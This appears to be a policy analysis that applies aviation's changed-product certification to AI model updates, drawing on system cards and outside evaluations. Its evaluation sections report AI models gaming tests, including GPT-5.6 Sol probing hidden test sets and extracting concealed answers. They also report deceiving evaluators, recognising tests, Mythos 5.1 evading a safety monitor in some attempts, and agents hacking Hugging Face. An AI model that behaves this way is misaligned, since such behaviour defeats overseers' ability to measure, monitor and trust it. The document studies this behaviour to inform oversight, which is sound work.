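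Safety standards change between one version of an aircraft and the next, so the FAA also has to decide which edition applies to the new version. The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, starts from the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. When the FAA (2000) issued the rule, it noted that manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and making more changes to old ones. The rule at first required a manufacturer to show that the whole changed product complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects, to match the agency's existing practice.

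Suppose a manufacturer wants to lengthen an airliner to carry more passengers. Under the FAA's guidance, it would work through these steps:

1. It names one approved configuration as the baseline and lists everything it will change.
2. It checks that the changes are not so extensive that the aircraft needs a new certificate. If it is willing to meet all the latest standards, it can skip the next step.
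3. It groups related changes and judges whether each group is significant. The longer fuselage makes the aircraft heavier, which may call for more thrust, so those three changes belong together. New cockpit electronics fitted at the same time serve a different purpose and count separately.
4. It lists the areas each group affects and the standard it proposes to meet for each one.
5. The FAA makes the final decision on all of this and can add requirements if the proposed standards would leave the aircraft unsafe.

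A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The guidance makes this less abstract with dozens of examples, including these for airliners:

| FAA's classification | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Changing the number of engines; moving from a high wing to a low one; replacing an all-metal aircraft with an all-composite one | New type certificate |
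| Significant | Lengthening the cabin; raising thrust or design weight by more than 10 per cent; changing the main structure from metal to composite | Latest standards for the change and the areas it affects, with some exceptions |
| Not significant | Fitting a new interior in a cabin of the same length; replacing steel brakes with carbon ones | Existing standards, if they are adequate |

The FAA ignores the name of the new version, because manufacturers choose names for business reasons. It also adds up small changes made since the manufacturer last brought the relevant standards up to date, so a company cannot stay under the threshold for a significant change by dividing a big change into small ones. If a manufacturer proposes a 5 per cent weight increase after earlier increases of 4 and 3 per cent, the FAA treats it as an increase of about 12 per cent, which is significant.

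A design change can affect areas of an aircraft that the manufacturer didn't modify. Adding a fuel tank, for instance, may alter how fuel moves between the existing tanks and how the gauges measure it. The whole fuel system, including the unchanged tanks, may then need new evidence of compliance.

### How old standards survive

Even after a significant change to an aircraft, the manufacturer can use the old standards for any area the change does not affect. It can also use them for an affected area if the latest standard would add little to safety or would be impractical to meet. It cannot use standards older than those already on the aircraft's certificate, and a few rules apply to every airliner regardless of age.

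"Impractical" means that the cost would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. The cost of revising drawings and paperwork and the size of the company's budget do not count. A manufacturer has a better case if a redesign would make the new version awkwardly different from the rest of its family, and if the existing fleet has a good record with the hazard. The FAA sees little sense in forcing changes on a well-understood design that has performed acceptably in service, unless the new standard responded to a fault in that design.

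The impracticality exception let the 737 MAX keep an older system for alerting pilots to faults. In 2020 Congress set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system. Boeing had not finished the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, so Congress lifted the deadline for them and required other safety improvements instead. An exception becomes expensive to end once it has shaped a family of aircraft and airlines have trained their pilots around it.

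The FAA can override an old standard that is plainly inadequate. For example, if a manufacturer fits an electronic speed and altitude display to an aircraft whose standards predate modern lightning-protection rules, the display must meet those rules even though the change does not count as significant.

The Special Committee asked a wide range of people in aviation whether the MAX would have received closer scrutiny, or been safer, if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate, and all the experts said no. For a new certificate, Boeing would have had to prove again that parts carried over unchanged from the previous 737 were safe. That is a strong argument for the derivative method, although many of the interviewees worked for Boeing, the FAA or others with a stake in the system. The committee wanted more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to the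 effect of many changes over time.

An AI regulator would have less reason than an aviation regulator to trust evidence from earlier versions. Airlines had flown earlier 737s for decades before the MAX, whereas a flagship AI model may have a successor after ten weeks. Millions of people may use the model in those weeks, which is plenty to find common faults but much weaker evidence about a rare misuse that nobody has yet attempted.

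### Changes the manufacturer can clear itself

Regulators leave much of the work on derivatives to the manufacturer. In the United States, the FAA delegates it to the manufacturer's approved staff. The FAA and Boeing divided the MAX 8's certification into 93 plans. The FAA at first delegated 35 of them to Boeing's authorised unit and kept 58, then delegated more as it grew more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work.

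In Europe, EASA approves the organisation itself. To get a design organisation approval, a company must show that it has competent staff and a system for checking its own designs, with independent verification inside the company. An approved company can classify a change as minor or major and approve minor changes without sending each one to EASA. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let experienced organisations approve certain major changes under agreed procedures.

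The two regulators check the delegated work differently. The FAA checks that the package is complete and reviews the high-risk areas, but GAO found that the agency does not usually re-examine the technical basis for the manufacturer's conclusions. EASA's engineers do examine that basis, choosing where to look according to risk.

A company that wants to modify an aircraft it did not design, for example to install different seats or a telephone system, needs a supplemental type certificate. The FAA had approved more than 75,000 of these by January 2022.

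AI developers make small changes so often that a regulator would need a shorter approval for them too. If five developers each updated a model every week, as Ball says they nearly do, a regulator that examined every update would have 260 cases a year in addition to any new models. The European system seems the better fit, because a developer could earn the right to approve its own small updates and lose it by misclassifying a large one as small. But developers would have to classify their changes correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, looked small and passed the company's own tests.

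### How AI laws treat a modified model

Existing AI rules contain parts of the derivative method, although none of them is an approval system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest. It lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model", for instance one that has already been through the full risk assessment and whose risks the developer found acceptable. For any one risk, such as help with biological weapons, the developer can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if:

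- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the new model scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk.

The developer then does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. Judging each risk separately resembles the FAA's use of affected areas, because a model that has improved only at hacking could get a lighter review for biology. The main difference is that the developer classifies its own model. The code also lets developers disregard small gains, and it has no clear equivalent of the FAA's rule for adding them up. If each accepted model could serve as the reference for the next, a series of small gains could produce a model much more capable than the last one outsiders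 examined.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large first training run, and all later training by the same developer belongs to the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For an original that took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

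The one-third rule works roughly like the supplemental type certificate, since it determines when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modification. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Under the guidelines, a large round of post-training could create a new model if a customer did it, but only a new version if the original developer did. The original developer must still keep its risk assessment up to date, so this difference matters less for safety than it would under a rule that required approval only for new models.

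California's SB 53 requires transparency reports for "substantially modified" models as well as new ones, but does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The aviation equivalent would be requiring Boeing to publish its own definition of a significant change and then follow it. Outsiders can check whether a developer is consistent, but two developers could treat similar updates differently and both comply.

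The draft federal Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary set the criteria for a "substantial" modification, and New York's RAISE Act also lets officials make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the federal draft, an auditor might have to issue a supplemental report if unexpected capabilities or major changes cast doubt on an earlier finding that the developer was managing catastrophic risk adequately. This condition is close to the FAA's test of whether the old assumptions still hold, and it would apply whatever the developer called the new version.

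The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. Under a 2022 law, the maker of an AI-based device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, can submit a plan for future changes with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make changes that follow it without a new application. This suits a tool with one medical purpose, because the company can say beforehand that it will retrain the software on more scans and release the new version only if accuracy stays above a stated level. A frontier developer often does not know what new skills a round of training will produce, so a comparable plan could cover routine fixes but probably not a major upgrade.

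### Developers' own rules for testing again

Some developers have set numerical thresholds for when a model needs to be tested again. They have usually measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. In its first safety framework, in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its own first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

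Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when automated tests in risky areas indicated that a model had gained fourfold in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no precise way to measure how much those improvements added. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic released a flagship model every 65 days on average. Six months covers nearly three releases at that rate, so roughly every third flagship would have needed the full assessment even if none had gained fourfold.

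These thresholds were internal rules, and the companies have since revised them. In 2026 Anthropic was using a method closer to aviation's. It published a comprehensive risk report on all its models at intervals, and a system card with each release describing how the new model changed that assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company may skip some laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. One example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

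### Aviation's questions for Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show how far a shorter approval process for derivatives could rely on what developers already publish. In each release, the two models share the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5 appeared on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade 69 days after that, on 9 November.

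If version 5 is treated as the new type, the question is whether the later two are derivatives. An FAA engineer would begin with construction, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the base model. The 5.1 card calls the model "a new large language model" and says that post-training followed pretraining, but its training section does not say whether Anthropic reused version 5's base model or how much computing it added. That section gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the month version 5 came out, so 5.1 must have been trained on later material than version 5 could have been. Anthropic could have done that with a new base model or by training the old one further, and the cutoff does not show which. The version numbers don't help either, since Anthropic chooses them as freely as Boeing chooses its model names.

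The card is much better on whether the old assumptions still hold. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 made a structured argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The 5.1 card goes through that argument claim by claim:

- **Models are unlikely to be good at covert action.** This claim came under the most pressure. On one test of whether a model can do something harmful without a monitoring system noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier model that had held the company's record. On another such test it did no better.
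- **Known faults in the models' behaviour are unlikely to do much harm.** Anthropic found nothing to change.
- **Tests and internal use support the assessment.** The evidence was somewhat weaker, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than they had used Mythos 5 when the August report came out.

Anthropic decided that none of this raised the overall risk above "low". Its reasoning about covert action depended partly on its having begun to use a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to monitor its systems. Mythos 5.1 got past this monitor in 22 per cent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Mythos Preview had got past the older monitor in 15 per cent. An aircraft engineer might argue in the same way that a heavier aircraft can stop safely because it has better brakes. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but 22 per cent is higher than 15, and a regulator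 would want to decide for itself whether the old claim still held.

It is fairly easy to tell whether hacking and biology were affected. Given crashes found in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. In biology, experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equally or less helpful, and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards. Under a derivative system, a regulator could reasonably have spent most of its time on hacking and covert action and less on biology.

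Version 5.2 looks like another release that Anthropic assessed by its changes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, describes the card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", or difference from an earlier assessment. Anthropic reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and says the model formalised the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A regulator following the FAA's approach would add these gains to those of version 5.1 and compare the total with version 5, the last model it had examined in full.

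### Base model, compute or capability

A derivative system needs a trigger, a condition that sends a release to full review. The three main candidates would have treated Mythos 5.1 differently:

| Trigger for full review | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Unclear from the card's account of training | Anyone with the developer's training records |
| Added compute | Unclear for the same reason | Anyone with the developer's training records |
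| Measured capability | Significant on some hacking tests, but not on the overall index | Anyone with access to the model and suitable tests |

The simplest rule to apply would require full review for each new base model. Developers know when they have started a large new training run, and a regulator could require them to disclose it in confidence. But post-training alone can make a model far more capable, as it did with o1. If the rule exempted every model built on an approved base, developers could make their largest improvements in post-training and avoid full review for years.

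A threshold for added compute would trigger full approval for large rounds of post-training, especially if the regulator counted them together. Suppose a base model took 10²⁶ operations to train and the developer used 2 × 10²⁵ on each later round. One round adds 20 per cent, which is under the Commission's one-third threshold, but two rounds add 40 per cent and exceed it. The weakness of this test is that compute measures the effort put into a change rather than its effect on the model's abilities. An efficient new method might add dangerous skills with 5 per cent of the original compute, while a large run might mostly make a model better at minor languages.

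Measured capability is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but whether a gain counts as significant depends on the scale. Suppose the regulator copied the FAA and treated a gain of more than 10 per cent as significant. Mythos 5.1 produced 11 per cent more working Firefox exploits than Mythos 5, which would just qualify. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, it reached the top score on 17 targets instead of 13, a gain of 31 per cent, but it was slightly worse at finding the flaws. Anthropic's overall capability index rose from 159.46 to 161.98, or 1.6 per cent, but that percentage means little because the index is anchored by giving an older model an arbitrary score of 130. Boeing and the FAA can agree on what 10 per cent more thrust means because thrust has a natural zero and an agreed unit.

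Small differences are also uncertain. Anthropic gives 95 per cent ranges of 156.30 to 165.46 for Mythos 5 and 158.20 to 169.00 for Mythos 5.1, which mostly overlap. The ranking can also change after release. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. By September, the recalculated index put Opus 5 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, and the new card described Opus 5 as the company's previous frontier. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a rule with a sharp cutoff could have produced opposite results less than six weeks apart.

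If new models were compared with the developer's best model, a large improvement in a cheaper model would also qualify for the shorter approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model did not advance the company's frontier, though it was the most capable Sonnet so far and posed more alignment risk than earlier Sonnets. Being behind the frontier is a sound reason for a lighter review if the stronger model has already passed a full one and the weaker model has safeguards at least as good, but a poor one if the company offers the stronger model only to vetted customers.

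All three triggers miss changes in how people can use a model. Fable 5.1's safeguards let any user search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5's had blocked. Loosening a filter needs no new base model, hardly any compute and no gain in skill, yet it changes what the public can do. Another example is OpenAI's "dots", continuously running agents introduced on 29 September 2026. They run on an existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI documented them in an appendix to that model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). The FAA treats operating a land aircraft from water as a significant change, even if the aircraft is much the same, because the original certification assumed a runway. Continuously running agents may similarly undermine tests that assumed a person would start each task and read the result.

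A workable rule would probably use several triggers. The developer would tell the regulator in confidence about any new base model, the compute added since the last full review, and any change to safeguards or intended use. The regulator would run a short, fixed set of capability tests and then decide for itself which review the release needed. A limit on the time between full reviews would catch small changes that add up. If a third of the 15 flagships a year needed a 90-day review and the rest a 20-day one, the regulator would have about two reviews under way on average, compared with nearly four if all of them took 90 days. The 20-day figure is only an illustration, and the reduction in workload would disappear if most releases needed the full review.

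The hardest part of aviation's method for AI developers to copy is identifying what a change leaves unaffected. Boeing can show that a new cabin interior does not affect the engines, because they are separate parts and engineers understand the connections between them. A language model uses many of the same weights for chemistry, programming and conversation, so training meant to improve one may alter the others. A developer can retest the others, but it has no design drawing that would show they are unchanged.

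## What reviewers have been able to do in the weeks available

A shorter review for derivatives is worth having only if testers can learn something useful in a few weeks. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and Anthropic has made similar arrangements. These testers have often found serious faults in the time they had, but they have rarely been able to show that a model was safe.

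### Tests before release

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI developers about safety, that five outside groups had tested o3 before its release: the American and British government institutes (now CAISI and the AI Security Institute) and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR mainly measures how much work a model can do without human help, while Apollo looks for signs that a model would deceive the people supervising it. The table gives six of their tests.

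| Model and release date | Tester and access | Main finding | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | METR had an earlier version for a week | It succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes | The tests were brief |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 Apr 2025 | METR had early versions for about three weeks | o3 sometimes cheated to get a better score | METR thought more effort would raise the scores |
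| Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Apollo had an early version | It deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it | Apollo's results did not cover the corrected version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 Nov 2025 | METR had the model, its written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about it | It was a modest improvement on GPT-5 | METR did not test alignment or help with weapons, or verify OpenAI's answers |
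| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo got an early version 12 days before release | Apollo saw no gross misbehaviour | The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could conclude little |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 Jun 2026 (preview) | METR had the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and raw reasoning | It was probably not far ahead of other leading models | The model cheated too much for METR to measure its abilities reliably |

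Published accounts often leave out how long a test took. METR (2026) describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, in some detail but does not say how many days the testing took.

Any given group also misses many releases. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of the group's model evaluations. Of the ten flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between August 2025 and early March 2026, only GPT-5 is on the list. Other organisations tested some of the rest.

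METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. The model then attempts all the tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)ᵇ)*

The exponent *b* describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. METR used 170 tasks to estimate a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95 per cent range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The task length for an 80 per cent success rate was much shorter, at about 30 minutes.

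METR concluded from this and other evidence that the model posed little risk of speeding up AI research more than tenfold or surviving on its own outside human control. The conclusion also relied on statements from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI said that it had not trained the model in a way that directly encouraged it to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it had shared any tools known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR assumed these statements were true, whereas an FAA inspector would check the equivalent claim about a test article against the drawings.

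### Finding faults and ruling them out

Short tests work best when they look for specific faults. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 OpenAI product that could use a web browser, and later found two flaws in the released version that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That year, Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 was also useful because Anthropic could correct the model before release.

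Three weeks can also be enough to find faults in a company's own defences. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. A government reviewer with similar access could learn useful things between two flagship releases.

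Showing that a fault is absent is much harder than showing that one is present. If testers try something *n* times and the model never misbehaves, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Testers can run more trials quickly, but however many they run, the calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

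### The American reviews of 2026

The US government began to intervene in releases in 2026, so its record is further evidence of how quickly reviewers can work. CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these agreements focused on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House then prepared an executive order on frontier models, but withdrew it when technology executives had already gathered for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump signed a revised order on 2 June.

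The order told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government early access to it for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes this as access before the model's broader release. Two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* and one by Pillsbury, specify that the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". The public may wait longer than 30 days if the developer starts with a limited preview for those partners.

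Early access could last at most thirty days, with no guarantee that officials would finish their tests in that time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) still advised developers to prepare for classified tests and to consider allowing for early access in their release plans.

The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable. Anthropic had published the system card for both only three days earlier. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the controls removed public access to the models.

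It is unclear how the controls ended. Fable had probably returned by 24 July, because that day's system card for Claude Opus 5 described it as Anthropic's most capable general-access model. If so, the public went without it for at most six weeks. Neither that description nor the Center for American Progress's account shows whether the government tested the models again, Anthropic changed anything, or officials simply changed their minds.

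OpenAI went through a gentler version of the process. It had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, and showed the government its plans and what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

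In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the June order called for, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. On 29 September, Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December the White House said six companies had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the year.

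The episode shows that the government can act quickly. It stopped public access to one company's models three days after their system card came out, and it cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 twelve days after a limited release. Officials had seen GPT-5.6's capabilities before that release, so the whole review took longer than 12 days. A review of only 12 days would do little to slow OpenAI's releases, since that is about a seventh of the company's average interval between flagships.

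Nobody outside the process can tell how much officials learned. If the government publishes neither its criteria nor its findings, outsiders can't distinguish 12 days of careful testing from 12 days of waiting for a signature. To judge the review, they would need to know which tests officials ran, what result would have led them to refuse, and whether OpenAI had to fix anything. They would also need more than two cases. So far, the GPT-5.6 decision is evidence that officials cleared the model quickly, but only weak evidence that they can review a model's safety that fast.

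The secrecy also means that developers cannot prepare evidence for a standard they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a strong critic of the administration, worries that a president could hold up one company's model while clearing a rival's. It accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to letting the executive branch impose them without public rules or a clear way to challenge them in court.

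Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model breaks into computer networks would help criminals. The FAA does not publish all of Boeing's test data, but it does publish its rules and normally asks for public comment on special conditions. An AI regulator could similarly publish its general criteria, the length of each review and a short statement of reasons, while keeping the dangerous details classified.

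### How a short test can mislead

Even a review with public criteria could underestimate a model. A language model's score depends partly on how much computing time it gets and on the software around it, which controls, for example, how the model uses tools and keeps track of a long task. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability *elicitation*, and it takes time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more elicitation would have raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini.

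The software used to run a model can greatly affect how capable it appears. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own software, but METR's rough estimate fell to less than an hour with Codex, the software OpenAI makes for programmers. METR could not use exactly the same tasks for both. Still, a hurried reviewer who tried only Codex might have concluded that the model was much less capable. Raising the token limit made less difference in this case. METR let the model process up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit it had used, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

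The tests can also be faulty. METR found seven tasks in that evaluation that were broken or unclear. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The higher estimate would not have changed METR's conclusion, but finding the broken tasks meant reading through many failed attempts by hand, work that testers are likely to skip when they are short of time.

By June 2026, cheating had become a bigger problem. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained, and in another it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR had not detected so much cheating in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

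| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. In November 2025 it had estimated that OpenAI's models might, in a bad case, reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and that anything below 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophes it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol is below 20 hours under METR's usual method and far above it under the other two, so a regulator with a 20-hour cutoff could not have used this test to decide.

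METR still thought that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared. In its system card, OpenAI likewise put the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but at "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. METR's judgement may well be correct, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's figures for an important part of it.

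Models can also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Tests often differ from real requests, for example by including an overly convenient chance to misbehave or a company that doesn't seem to exist. If a model notices, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act for a customer. This is why Apollo could conclude so little about Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before release.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not establish how often it notices a test. Apollo also had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. It may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without mentioning them. METR often saw the model reason about its test environment, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

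METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch a model cheating and concealing what it had done, it would probably catch more serious misconduct too. But a later model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, METR added, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR argued that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to determine whether that had happened, and could not do so by examining the finished model from outside.

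Some dangers also arise before there is a finished model to test. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing the models involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught this. Apollo adds that risk often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

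With another month, METR could have improved its tools, replaced broken tasks and written new ones that were harder to cheat on. It still could not have learned how OpenAI trained the model, or what the model did inside the company, unless OpenAI had shared the records.

### Reviews of the company instead of the release

METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR examined what could go wrong when the companies used these models themselves. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and did not depend on any model's release date.

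Outside reviews of companies' own risk reports have tended to appear after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model 35 days later, and its review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, on 8 May, 92 days after the release. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the second report. The reviews were useful for holding Anthropic to account, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

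Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could start much earlier. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

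### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

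By then METR was well into another assessment at Anthropic, which suggests what reviewers can do with longer access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

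METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even so, reviewers could not have produced a finding like this by testing one finished model for a few weeks, because it depends on several years of internal records.

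METR also checked part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Between those dates Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and four days after the review it announced version 5.2.

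Outsiders have had trouble checking METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. It said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

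A committee of British MPs asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White refused on Anthropic's behalf but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something was no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His argument seems right. A government regulator would need to see this kind of evidence, and regulators of aircraft and medicines routinely keep companies' secrets.

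Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that it is too small, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

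### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether models try to do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
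- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

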